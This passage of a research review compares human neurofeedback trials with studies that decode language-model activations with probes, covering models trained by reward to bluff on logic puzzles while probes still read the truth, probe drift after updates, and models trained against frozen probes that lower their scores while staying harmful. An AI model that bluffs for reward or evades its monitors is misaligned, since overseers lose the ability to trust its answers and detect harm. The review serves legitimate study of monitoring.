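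At 30 days, symptom scores had fallen by 8.8 points with real feedback and 10.5 with sham. At 60 days, they had fallen by 13.3 and 9.4, which favours real feedback but could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Symptom improvement did not correlate with improved control of the amygdala at any point. Both groups had repeatedly listened to accounts of their traumas, which is a kind of exposure therapy and may explain why both improved.

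Berman, Cowansage and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of neurofeedback training efficacy and neural mechanisms*, combined this trial with others. Most of the trials used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. In five trials, EEG neurofeedback reduced symptoms by 1.32 standard deviations more than a waiting list, usual treatment or no treatment did, which is a very large effect. The advantage over sham neurofeedback was 0.43 standard deviations in the only EEG trial that made that comparison and 0.05 in two fMRI trials. Neither result was distinguishable from zero.

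It is hard to tell from these trials whether the benefit is a placebo effect. Almost all the EEG trials lacked a sham group and both fMRI trials had one, so the effect of the control can't easily be separated from the effect of using EEG or fMRI. The fMRI trials also gave much less training, 32 minutes in total in one and 90 in the other, compared with 150 minutes or more in the EEG trials. Berman and colleagues rate their confidence in all of these results as low or very low.

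Their review also compares changes in the brain with changes in symptoms. In two trials, patients learned with practice to lower an EEG signal that estimates amygdala activity, and later scans showed that they could also lower activity in the amygdala itself. Yet the patients who gained the most control did not see their symptoms improve more than the rest. In one trial, some patients trained while listening to their own trauma story and others while listening to repetitive jazz. Both groups improved more than patients who received only their usual treatment.

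A missing correlation in a small trial is weak evidence, because symptom scores are noisy and the trial could miss a modest relationship. But the opposite aims of the two fMRI trials are another reason for doubt. One trained patients to lower amygdala activity after hearing about a trauma, while the other trained veterans to raise it while recalling happy memories. These aims are compatible, since the amygdala responds to pleasant events as well as threats, but they mean that amygdala activity alone can't serve as a readout of PTSD.

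The veterans' results suggest that the useful change may be a stronger connection between the amygdala and part of the prefrontal cortex. By the last session, the trained group had become worse at raising amygdala activity, but those in whom this connection had strengthened reported greater relief. A decoder of that connection might be a better training target, although the trained group as a whole did not improve significantly more than the sham group.

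Not all comparisons with sham have been disappointing. *Current Status of Neurofeedback for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder* describes a double-blind study of healthy soldiers that used the same EEG estimate of amygdala activity. Compared with soldiers who received control neurofeedback, the trained soldiers became better at recognising and describing their own feelings and responded faster in a test with emotional distractions. The study aimed to build resilience to stress, so it doesn't show that the training relieves a disorder.

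### Feeling successful

In *Subjective regulation success mediates the influence of neurofeedback performance on mood*, Klöbl, Robinson and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of these improvements in data from 25 healthy people who attended up to six sessions. In each session, participants practised three tasks: lowering activity in the amygdala, lowering it in the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex (a region linked to depression), and raising it in both. They knew the tasks only by colour and did not know which direction they were training.

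Participants' control did not improve consistently over the six sessions, but they felt better afterwards when they believed they had done well. On the researchers' transformed scale, the estimated effect on depressed mood through this sense of success was −0.98 for lowering amygdala activity, −0.83 for lowering cingulate activity and −0.72 for raising both. If the change in brain activity were responsible, raising and lowering it should have had opposite effects.

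The design weakens this argument. Participants filled in the mood questionnaires once before and once after a session that contained all three tasks, so a change in mood can't be attributed to any one task. Someone who felt successful at everything would produce the same pattern. Participants also rated their success and their mood at about the same time, and people in a good mood may judge their performance more generously.

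An experiment that Klöbl and colleagues cite avoids this last problem, because the researchers decided how much success people saw. People with depression received a placebo infusion and then watched a fake display of its effect on their brains. They reported better moods when the display showed a bigger effect. In another study, depressed patients who trained a visual region improved about as much as those who trained regions involved in emotion.

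Feeling in control may be a real benefit, particularly for someone whose illness makes them feel helpless. But because that feeling may itself improve mood, a better mood after training is not evidence that the brain has changed as intended.

The same dispute has surrounded neurofeedback for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder for years. Klöbl and colleagues describe EEG studies in which real feedback did no better than sham for this and other conditions. They also cite a critical review that attributes improvements in the disorder partly to how persuasive people find impressive brain technology. The finding that muscle relaxation helps about as much as brain-wave feedback fits this view.

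Defenders reply that some trials used a poor training method, in which the target became harder as a person improved so that the same share of attempts always earned a reward. Learning then brought no extra reward, so people had little reason to keep changing their brain activity. Such a trial can't show that better-designed training would fail. But its participants still had steady success, which may be why they felt better without any lasting change in the brain.

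### People who never learn to control the signal

Many participants never gain control. *Can we predict real‐time fMRI neurofeedback learning success from pretraining brain activity?* (Haugg, Sladky and colleagues, 2020) cites eight fMRI studies in which an average of about 38% of participants failed to reach the training goal. Haugg, Sladky and colleagues selected studies that reported such failures, so the share across the whole field may be lower. The share also depends on where each study set its goal.

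Haugg and colleagues then searched data from 401 people in 24 studies for measures that predict who will fail to learn. People whose target region responded more strongly in a task before training learned slightly better, but no measure predicted success reliably across studies. None of the 24 studies used decoded patterns, so the results may not apply to DecNef. A learner may fail because the decoder requires activity that the brain rarely produces, as the experiments with monkeys showed.

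Researchers sometimes compare participants who learned the task with those who didn't. In *fMRI neurofeedback facilitates anxiety regulation in females with spider phobia*, participants learned to lower activity in the insula, a region involved in bodily feelings. Three months later, fear of spiders had fallen in both this group and the control group, with no significant difference between them. Within the neurofeedback group, however, participants who had lowered their insula activity more also tended to show a larger drop in fear (r = 0.64 on one questionnaire).

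This correlation suggests that the training helped those who mastered it, but it could also arise because people who are more motivated, or already better at calming themselves, do well at both the training and overcoming their fear. The weaker correlation in the control group (r = 0.26) doesn't rule this out, because in groups this small the two correlations could easily differ by chance.

Poor learning may also partly explain why average effects are small. Chiasson, Boylan and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Neurofeedback training on performance in laboratory tasks*, reviewed 64 studies of healthy adults who performed cognitive or emotional tasks. Only 44% of the reported tests were significant. That is far more than the roughly 5% expected by chance, but researchers may not have reported every test they ran.

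The median effect in the fMRI studies was 0.54 standard deviations, but the average was 0.27 when the reviewers gave larger studies more weight. Across the fMRI and EEG studies, those with larger samples tended to find smaller effects (a correlation of −0.39), which usually means that small studies overstate the effect. The type of control group made no detectable difference, unlike in the PTSD trials.

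The three fear studies analysed 17 or 18 people each, so their effects on skin conductance and the amygdala may well shrink in larger trials. The planned PTSD trial could miss a smaller effect on its own outcome, because its researchers chose the number of patients to detect an effect of 0.68 standard deviations, about two and a half times the weighted average in the fMRI studies of healthy people.

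## Decoded states in language models that were not trained on them

Experiments that train a language model against a probe need a baseline, just as a clinical trial needs a sham group to show how much patients improve without the real training. A probe's score can change a great deal even when nobody trains on it. A request in the prompt or training for an unrelated goal may be enough to change it.

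### Neurofeedback in the prompt

Ji-An and colleagues built their version of neurofeedback from first-person descriptions of moral and immoral acts. They ran each sentence through a model, averaged the activations at one layer over the sentence's tokens, and measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction, the target axis. They gave each sentence one of two labels, depending on whether this value was high or low, then put many labelled sentences into the prompt (256 in the main comparisons) without explaining the labels.

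The model had one of three tasks. In the reporting task, it predicted the label of a new sentence. In explicit control, it wrote its own sentence to match a given label. In implicit control, the researchers supplied the label and a randomly chosen sentence, then measured whether the activations on that sentence moved toward the label.

One target axis was the direction of a probe fitted to tell moral sentences from immoral ones. The others were principal components, directions ranked by how much of the natural variation in the activations they explain. Llama 3.1 8B reported the morality axis best, early components less well and late components worst. Explicit control was also strongest on the morality axis and weakest on late components. It was stronger in larger models, and Llama 3.1 70B could sometimes push its activations beyond their normal range on an axis. Implicit control had much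 smaller effects.

Ji-An and colleagues compare this to the monkeys that could learn new cursor maps only inside the intrinsic manifold. The comparison is loose because the monkeys learned by trial and error over hundreds of attempts, while the models imitated examples in a single attempt.

A prompt aimed at one axis also moved others, and an early component usually moved less in response to the prompt aimed at it than to prompts aimed at other axes.

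### The same test with the text held constant

A model can succeed at explicit control without any access to its own activations. If the sentences with one label describe kind acts, the model can write another kind sentence, as any reader of the prompt could, and its activations will move along the morality axis because the text is about kindness. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, raise this objection and extend it to implicit control. The model may plan a kind sentence, and traces of that plan may remain in its activations even though the researchers have replaced its output with their own sentence.

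They therefore designed a test closer to DecNef. The model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and received a score from 0 to 100 after each turn. The researchers told it at the start to maximise the score but did not explain what the score measured. The score came from a probe for positive sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. It rose with the probe's output in one condition, fell with it in a second, and was random in a third. After each turn, outside the feedback loop, the researchers also asked the model to classify the sentence, for example as positive or negative.

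Aoki and colleagues ran the test on four models, three datasets and five layers. They compared the normal and reversed scales on two measures, the probe's output and the model's own classification, for a total of 120 comparisons. The difference was significant in the expected direction in 45 of them.

| | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | 24 of 40 |
| Moral acceptability | 13 of 40 |
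| Truth | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 30 |
| Two Llama 3.1 models together | 20 of 60 |

Every effect was below 0.5 standard deviations or the equivalent for proportions. If the means of two bell-shaped distributions differ by 0.5 standard deviations, a random score from the higher distribution is higher than a random score from the lower one only about 64% of the time.

On the sentiment data, the probe's output at the middle layer rose over the 50 turns in all three conditions, including the control with random scores, so the rise alone is not evidence of learning.

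Still, 45 significant results out of 120 are far more than chance would produce, but they may not reflect control. The model can read its scores, and whenever the probe's output is above 0.5, the normal scale shows higher numbers than the reversed one. A conversation full of high scores could make the activations look more positive without any attempt to change them. That would fit the concentration of significant results in the sentiment data. Showing the model scores from another session, as sham neurofeedback does with people, would help separate the two explanations.

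The two studies probably disagree mainly because one left clues in the text and the other removed them. But Aoki and colleagues also replaced labelled examples with a single number per turn, which makes the task harder in a different way. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement.

Trial and error also needs variation, such as the natural fluctuations in a person's brain activity. If a model repeats the same sentence and its words are chosen without randomness, its activations vary only because the conversation grows longer. Its weights also stay fixed, whereas a person's neural connections can change over days of training. A poor result on this test is therefore weak evidence that models lack the ability, and Aoki and colleagues say that failure does not rule it out.

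Neither study shows a change in disposition. The clearest effects came from letting the model choose its words, and these effects are not stored in the weights, so they would not carry over into a new conversation. The more immediate concern for anyone monitoring a model with a probe is that the model can improve its probe score through the text it writes.

### A model that learned to bluff

Unlike prompting, reinforcement learning changes a model's weights and can leave it with a new disposition. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models with rewards that could favor unsupported claims. Their motivating example is a model that checks computer programs. It can prove that a program has a bug by giving an input that makes the program fail. But no finite set of tests can prove that a program is correct, so a reward based on tests will also reward the answer "correct"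 whenever the tests miss a bug.

The researchers reproduced this problem in logic puzzles, where they knew every answer. Each puzzle gives some facts, some rules and a goal. For example, if p1 and p2 are facts, p1 and p2 together imply p3, and p3 implies p4, then the goal p4 is derivable. If the last rule is instead that p6 implies p4, and nothing establishes p6, the goal is underivable. They made each underivable puzzle by changing one such condition in a derivable one, so the two had the same facts, number of rules and length.

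The model had to support the answer "derivable" with a proof and the answer "underivable" with a list of everything that could be derived. A program checked the proof or list and assigned rewards as follows.

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| "Derivable" with a valid proof | 1 |
| "Derivable" without a valid proof | 0.6 |
| "Underivable" with a valid list | r |
| "Underivable" with an invalid list | 0 |

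When the goal is underivable, the answer "derivable" is a bluff that always earns 0.6. The honest answer earns r only if the list is valid, and the model, a version of Qwen2.5-3B, gave a valid list 77% of the time before training. Honesty therefore earns a higher reward on average if 0.77 · r is more than 0.6, which requires r to be above about 0.78.

When r was 0.62, an honest attempt earned 0.48 on average. The share of underivable puzzles that the model answered honestly fell from 99% to 1 or 2% within 40 training steps, and then to zero. When r was 0.83, an honest attempt earned 0.64, and the share answered honestly was 94% and 96% at the end of two training runs.

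Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to predict from the last token of the prompt whether the goal was derivable, and it was 99% accurate. The training itself used no probe. Afterwards, they applied the original probe to the trained models and also refitted it to each one. The table shows six runs, ordered by the average reward for an honest attempt at the start of training divided by the reward for a bluff.

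| Honest reward ÷ bluff reward | Honest answers on underivable puzzles | Frozen probe, accuracy at original cutoff | Frozen probe, AUROC | Refitted probe, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | 50.8% | 0.916 | 97.5% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 54.2% | 0.966 | 97.5% |
| 0.93 (run 2) | 35% | 87.1% | 0.999 | 98.3% |
| 0.93 (run 1) | 76% | 91.7% | 0.998 | 98.3% |
| 1.07 | 94% | 95.8% | 1.000 | 98.8% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 99.2% | 1.000 | 99.6% |

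In the first two rows, the frozen probe ranks the puzzles well but classifies them little better than chance, because most underivable puzzles scored above zero, its cutoff for "derivable". The activations of the ten models that had stopped answering honestly still separated the two kinds of puzzle, with average scores of 22 to 27 for derivable puzzles and 2 to 13 for underivable ones. In the models that stayed honest, underivable puzzles averaged −9 to −18.

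Training had changed what the models said, but a probe could still read the right answer. This is stronger evidence than Jayabahu's game provides, because the prompt in that game stated the secret bit. Here the model has to work out whether the goal is derivable, so the probe can't simply be reading a copied word.

The probe may partly read the answer the model is about to give. The model was 99% honest when the researchers fitted the probe, so its answers almost always matched the truth, much as in Jayabahu's aliased probes. This could explain why the scores of underivable puzzles rose as the model began to call them derivable. But it can't easily explain the run that ended 35% honest, in which the frozen probe classified 87% of all puzzles correctly although the model answered only about two thirds of them correctly.

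The refitted probe was 97.5% accurate in a model that never answered honestly and 99.6% accurate in one that always did, so an auditor relying on it would hardly have noticed the difference. With the frozen probe at its original cutoff, the auditor would have noticed a change but might have concluded that the model could no longer solve the puzzles.

A further comparison suggests that the reward caused the bluffing, rather than any lack of knowledge. In four runs, r was 0.74, slightly too low at first for honesty to be the better-rewarded choice. Honest answers became rarer, then recovered to between 68% and 85% because training had made the models' lists valid more often, which raised the reward for honesty. In four other runs, honest answers received the same reward at random 77% of the time, whether or not the list was valid. All four models ended up bluffing almost every time, although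 refitted probes still decoded the truth with at least 97.5% accuracy.

The probe results come from one small model and one kind of puzzle. On harder puzzles the original probe was only 90% accurate, and its AUROC in the bluffing models was between 0.895 and 0.953. Bottman and Oblomkov did not use the probe to intervene on the model, so they did not test whether the decoded information affected its answers.

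### How far probes drift under ordinary training

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, measured representation drift in a version of OLMo-3 7B that its developers trained by reinforcement learning to write code. The prompt assigned a one-word task to each of several names, added some distracting text and asked for one name's task. A probe decoded the correct task, a property unrelated to safety, from the activations.

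Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 with the frozen probe and to 0.792 with a probe refitted at each checkpoint. Refitting therefore recovered 0.078 of the 0.150 that the frozen probe lost, or about half. The information needed for that half was still linearly decodable from the later model, but the frozen probe no longer decoded it correctly.

The remaining loss of 0.072 is harder to interpret, because the model may have kept less of the information or stored it in a form that a linear probe reads less well. The model's own answers also became less accurate, falling from 0.590 to 0.510 with ten pairs in the prompt, which suggests that some of the change was real. But the same paper also reports no detectable trend in a refitted probe on this training run, so the 0.072 loss is uncertain. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the gap between the two probes does not distinguish a change of direction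 from a loss of information.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested four kinds of safety probe on two models, before and after twelve kinds of update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a frozen probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. The damage also depended heavily on what the probe read.

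| What the probe detected | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information in a text | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Unsafe requests versus safe ones that resemble them | 7.9% | 0.0% |

These percentages cover all the updates, including quantization. The cases are not independent, since the same probe and layer combinations tended to fail under every fine-tuning method. Even so, a fall of 0.05 after fine-tuning is common even when the training does not target the probe. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same difference between quantization and fine-tuning on refusals.

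Refitting the probes recovered most of the accuracy they had lost (a median of 98% in 42 cases). Duan also repaired frozen probes without new labels, by running the same prompts through the old and new models and finding a map A that turns the new activations into approximations of the old ones. The old probe is then applied to A·x instead of x, where x is a new activation. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, though a probe had to regain only half of its loss or reach an AUROC of 0.70 to count as repaired. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations did not work.

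*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a similar repair in nine out of nine cases. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, so rotation of the old direction doesn't fully explain the drift. After another kind of training, freshly fitted probes also lost accuracy, from which the paper infers that the information itself was gone. But the information may still have been present in a form the probes couldn't read, as happened in Fel and colleagues' simulated network.

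Drift also depends on when researchers freeze the probe. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probes that detect whether a model represents its situation as a test. In OLMo models, the probe direction fitted before post-training (the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant) differed from the later ones by about 44 degrees in the 7B model and 34 degrees in the 32B model. The directions fitted after each stage of post-training differed from one another by less than four degrees. A probe frozen on the raw model may therefore start with a large mismatch that later training did not cause. Freezing the probe later does not guarantee stability, since Duan's models had already been through post-training.

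Where the probe reads also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied how models judge who wrote a text. Post-training had little effect on probes that read the text itself. At the last position, where the answer forms, even probes fitted to the post-trained model decoded authorship less well than before post-training in four of six model families, on at least one set of texts.

A refitted probe's score can also rise when the model wasn't trained against the probe. In OLMo-2 7B, the score of Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after the first stage of post-training, while the model's own errors fell from 194 to 58 out of 400. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), refitted probes for truth made fewer errors on post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on the base models. So if a score improves after training against a probe, the improvement may come partly from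 ordinary training.

### When the score falls because the model changed

Drift can accompany harmful changes in a model's answers. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on made-up documents to give them unusual behaviours. As a side effect, the models began to treat unrelated fictional things as real. Qwen3-14B's estimated probability that the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, is real rose from 3% to 53%. The AUROC of a frozen probe that distinguishes real things from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65. Because the model's answers had also changed, treating this fall as a fault in the probe would miss a real change in the model.

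Llama 3.3 70B showed nearly the opposite mismatch. The gap between the probabilities it gave to real and fictional things shrank from 86.5 to 50.3 percentage points, but the frozen probe's AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high while the two groups' scores move closer together, and a stable AUROC doesn't show that the state is unchanged.

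### A fixed cutoff can fail while the ranking holds

AUROC also does not depend on the cutoff. If training adds the same amount to every score, the ranking stays the same, but more scores exceed the cutoff. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how often this happens with probes that flag harmful prompts. They set each cutoff so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probe and cutoff to an updated model.

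In 11 of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged rose or fell by at least a factor of two. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC, however, never changed by more than 0.0058. Resetting the probe's cutoff with harmless prompts restored the intended rate in all nine comparisons from the first phase of the study.

When a model learns to evade a probe, its scores can cross the probe's cutoff while the classes stay separable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* trained a model against a frozen harmfulness probe, and the average score for harmful text crossed into the safe region while harmful and harmless text stayed separable. In Bottman and Oblomkov's puzzles, scores also crossed a fixed cutoff without losing their separation, although nobody had penalised the probe's output. This pattern after training therefore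 doesn't prove that the model learned to conceal anything.

A better test would train a second copy of the model the same way but without the probe's penalty. If the frozen probe's score falls by 0.15 in both copies, ordinary drift could explain the whole fall. If the score falls much further in the copy with the penalty, and that copy still behaves harmfully, the penalty has probably trained the model to evade the probe. If that copy's behaviour isn't tested, the larger fall could equally mean that the penalty worked as intended.

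## Experiments that train a model by gradients through a probe

A probe's score can drift even when nobody trains on it, so an experiment that trains on the score needs a comparison run that differs as little as possible. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, published in September 2026, includes such a comparison. The researchers trained copies of the same models on the same prompts with the same kind of penalty, keeping the probe frozen for some copies and letting it keep adapting to the model for others.

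### Models, data and objective

Two of the models readily helped with harmful requests. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 had never learned to refuse them. Llama 3 8B Instruct had learned to, but the researchers started from a version without the directions that carry refusal. They studied honesty in Qwen3-14B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

At each training step, the model answered eight prompts chosen to bring out the unwanted behaviour and eight that were not. The probe scored every token of the answers, and gradient descent lowered the loss

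L = (average of max(0, 1 + z) over the tokens) + β · D.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's word probabilities on ordinary requests have moved from those of the original model. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original. β was 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models. Training changed only a small set of added weights. It lasted 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for dishonesty, so each model was trained on at most 800 of its own answers.

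The harmfulness probes were trained on 1,500 labelled answers from a public dataset, half of them harmful, and read only layer 19. The dishonesty probes were trained on honest and dishonest answers from a dataset about instructed deception, and read 16 layers. The researchers tried both single linear probes and sets of 16 probes, in which a token counts as safe only if all 16 classify it as safe. Some of these sets read the activations directly, and others read a nonlinear transformation of them.

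In the updated condition, the researchers ran the labelled answers through the changed model after every step and trained the probe further on the new activations. In a third condition, they instead fitted a new probe from scratch each time.

### Frozen probes failed and updated probes worked

The researchers graded the harmfulness of answers to 100 harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how much usable help each answer gave. With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 for every model and every kind of probe. From each run, they then took the least harmful checkpoint that kept at least 95% of the original model's general ability and tested it on 40 new requests.

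| Harmfulness on new requests | Mistral, one linear probe | Mistral, 16 nonlinear probes | Llama, one linear probe | Llama, 16 nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Fitted from scratch each step | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The ordinary Llama 3, with its refusals intact, scored 0.09. The frozen and updated runs differed only in the updating, so ordinary drift can't explain the gap between them.

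The researchers also compared probe training with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains a model to prefer the better of two written answers and doesn't use activations. With 750 pairs of answers, DPO lowered harmfulness to 0.15 in Mistral but only to 0.52 in Llama. The updated probes therefore did better than DPO with a similar amount of data, though DPO nearly matched them on Mistral when given 5,000 pairs.

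The updated models kept most of their general ability. The updated Llama models lost the most in following instructions, where accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.51. The ordinary Llama 3 scored 0.52 on the same test, so the drop may be a normal effect of safety training, or noise in a test of 100 prompts.

### Why updating the probe mattered

The penalty applied to every answer, including harmless ones. An easy way to lower it is to add the same vector d, with w·d negative, to all activations. This lowers every score equally without requiring the model to write anything different. This is roughly what happened with the frozen probe, whose average scores fell for both harmful and harmless answers.

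An updated probe removes this option. Its score is roughly

z = w·(h − m),

where m is the midpoint between the average activations of the labelled harmful answers and those of the labelled harmless ones. Adding d to everything moves h and m equally and leaves z unchanged. The penalty falls only if the activations behind the model's own answers move toward the harmless examples and away from the harmful ones.

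It is less obvious why the model's *text* changed, because the loss has an activation term but no text term. For a fixed answer, training adjusts the weights to produce activations that the probe scores as safer, without rewarding the model for writing a different answer.

The most likely explanation involves the layers above the probe, which turn activations into words. A penalty at layer 19 sends no gradient to those layers, so only the D term trains them, and it keeps them behaving as before on ordinary requests. When the lower layers produce activations that resemble those of a harmless answer, the upper layers therefore continue as if writing one. With a frozen probe, the shift was present in all text, so the D term could train the upper layers to ignore it. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but it fits their models' strange answers.

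### Harmless answers without refusals

The trained models rarely refused. At the selected checkpoints trained with updated probes, at most 1% of answers openly declined the request. Sometimes the models interpreted the request as a harmless one, as when one answered the question about bombs with a recipe for something harmless. Other answers looked compliant but contained nothing usable. When asked for a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency, one model wrote code that imported some standard libraries, set a few variables and called functions that don't exist.

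Many answers made no sense. The model answered a request for fake customer reviews with an empty list numbered 1 to 61, and a question about counterfeiting with a rambling passage about the beauty of nature.

One answer is particularly hard to call safer. When asked how to manipulate someone into suicide, the model called this a wonderful topic, then mostly listed warning signs and ways to support a person in distress. The advice was benign, but the opening gave no sign that the model had detected anything wrong with the request.

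The researchers checked for one side effect, refusal of harmless requests, using 250 prompts such as questions that use alarming words innocently. The trained models refused at most 6% of them, compared with 1% or 2% before training. These models rarely refuse anything, so counting refusals can't tell us whether they misread harmless requests or answer them with nonsense.

### A safer disposition or a changed perception?

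The reinterpreted answers suggest that training changed how the model interprets the request, or at least how it represents the answer it is writing. But the models retained the concept of harm. Linear probes fitted from scratch on the updated models separated harmful from harmless text with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. When the researchers applied a fresh probe to a dessert recipe that a model had written in reply to a question about bombs, the word "bomb" received the highest scores.

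That could mean that the model still recognised the request as dangerous, or that the word has violent associations wherever it appears. The September probes scored only the answers. A probe applied at the end of the request, before the answer began, would be more informative. If it still detected harm, the model would have recognised the danger and answered differently anyway, which is closer to a changed disposition. If it no longer detected harm, the model's perception of the request would have changed.

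Attacks give some evidence that training changed more than how the models open their answers. In one attack, the researchers wrote the first words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. The ordinary Llama 3 scored 0.59 for harmfulness, while the Llama models trained with updated probes scored 0.14 with a single probe and 0.07 with the set of 16. Conventional safety training often mainly affects the first few words, whereas the probe penalty applied to every token. The models trained with updated probes also withstood the removal of refusal directions. The models whose probes the researchers fitted from scratch at each step were less robust, and three of the four became more harmful by 0.18 to 0.22.

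Further training had a much larger effect. When the researchers fine-tuned four of the trained Llama models on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations, harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83 in the model trained with 16 updated probes, and from 0.08 to 0.91 in one whose single probe they had refitted from scratch. The ordinary Llama 3 ended at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning.

This counts heavily against calling the result a safer disposition, if a disposition is a lasting tendency. The safety disappeared even though nobody in this test was trying to remove it. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the probe training had added a small correction to a model that had already lost its refusals, and that more fine-tuning overwrote this correction. If they are right, a model that starts with ordinary safety training might keep more of the benefit.

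Training with updated probes changed the models' behaviour across new requests and several attacks, so it changed more than the readout. It is still unclear whether the training changed what the models perceived or how willing they were to help, but the change was fragile in either case.

### Why the honesty results looked different

Training Qwen3-14B against updated dishonesty probes produced few of these oddities. The score on MASK, which tests honesty under pressure, rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, to 0.70 with 16 nonlinear probes, and to 0.75 with 16 linear probes.

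For example, one prompt asked for a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model invented whistleblowers and secret memos, while the trained model said the claim was unfounded and described the fossil evidence. Another prompt gave the model the role of a public relations assistant for the Church of Scientology and asked it to answer yes or no to whether members had targeted critics. The original model answered no, contradicting its own stated belief, and the trained model answered yes.

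The size of the gains is uncertain for two reasons. The test had 100 questions, so the standard error of a difference between two models is about 0.07. The researchers also used the same questions to choose the most honest checkpoint from each run and to report its score, which favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. The gain of 0.28 is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but the gain of 0.16 is much less secure. The gains also varied by type of question. With the single probe, honesty rose from 0.17 to 0.50 on requests for disinformation but stayed at 0.60 on questions about statistics. The nonlinear set raised the statistics score to 0.90.

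The researchers report frozen probes only for harmfulness. Updating may have been just as important for honesty, but the experiment doesn't show it.

Even in the original model, a probe fitted to instructed deception separated honest from dishonest answers on MASK with an AUROC of only 0.73. Training therefore improved behaviour in a setting where the probe worked poorly. This makes the honesty result more persuasive, because if the model had learned only to satisfy the probe, there would be little reason to expect its answers to improve there.

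The behaviour that generalised may still be narrower than honesty. The training prompts instructed the model to deceive, and many MASK prompts also push it to say something false on somebody's behalf, so a model that had learned to disregard such instructions would do well on both. When asked for a social media post arguing that the Earth is flat, the trained model wrote one mocking the idea, which some people would call honest and others a failure to do what the user asked. Neither dataset shows how the model behaves when it could itself gain by lying.

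Honesty may have been easier to train because the model already had a good alternative. Qwen3-14B could give the true answer, and did so almost half the time before training. The Llama and Mistral models had no working refusal behavior. When training pushes such a model away from harmful text, the model has to produce some other continuation, and a recipe or a list of bare numbers will pass the probe as well as a polite refusal would.

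The honesty model was also larger than the harmfulness model and wrote out its reasoning, and its penalty covered 16 layers rather than one. The researchers did not vary these features separately. A simple test would be to repeat the harmfulness training on a model that can still refuse but often doesn't.

### Reducing toxicity in a small model

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, studied a case in which the training data rewarded the unwanted behaviour. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, respond to toxic comments from an online forum. A separate text classifier judged whether each response was toxic. Each probe learned to predict that judgment from the model's activations for 500 responses.

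In the gradient arm, they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic comments and added the probe's estimate p of the probability of toxicity to the usual loss:

L = (loss for predicting the comments) + λ · p.

The aim was to let a model learn from unfiltered data without picking up the data's tone. The probes stayed frozen. One version used a single probe, and another rotated through ten.

The preference arm trained the model with DPO, without a gradient through a probe. The untrained model wrote five responses to each comment, and Wehner and Fritz used the probe to select the least and most toxic. DPO then trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. For comparison, they also selected pairs with the text classifier. After training, they tested the probes used in training, two held-out probes, and two probes refitted to the trained model.

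| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Same, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Same, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| Preference pairs picked by text classifier | 11% | not applicable | 0.866 | 0.770 |
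| Preference pairs picked by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference pairs picked by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 22% or 23% of responses were toxic, so the gradient penalty hardly helped. With 100 test prompts, the difference between 38% and 35% is three responses, which could easily be due to chance. Raising λ from 1 to 1,000 made no consistent difference. Across three ways of combining ten probes, toxicity ranged from 32% to 42%, compared with 40% without the penalty in those runs.

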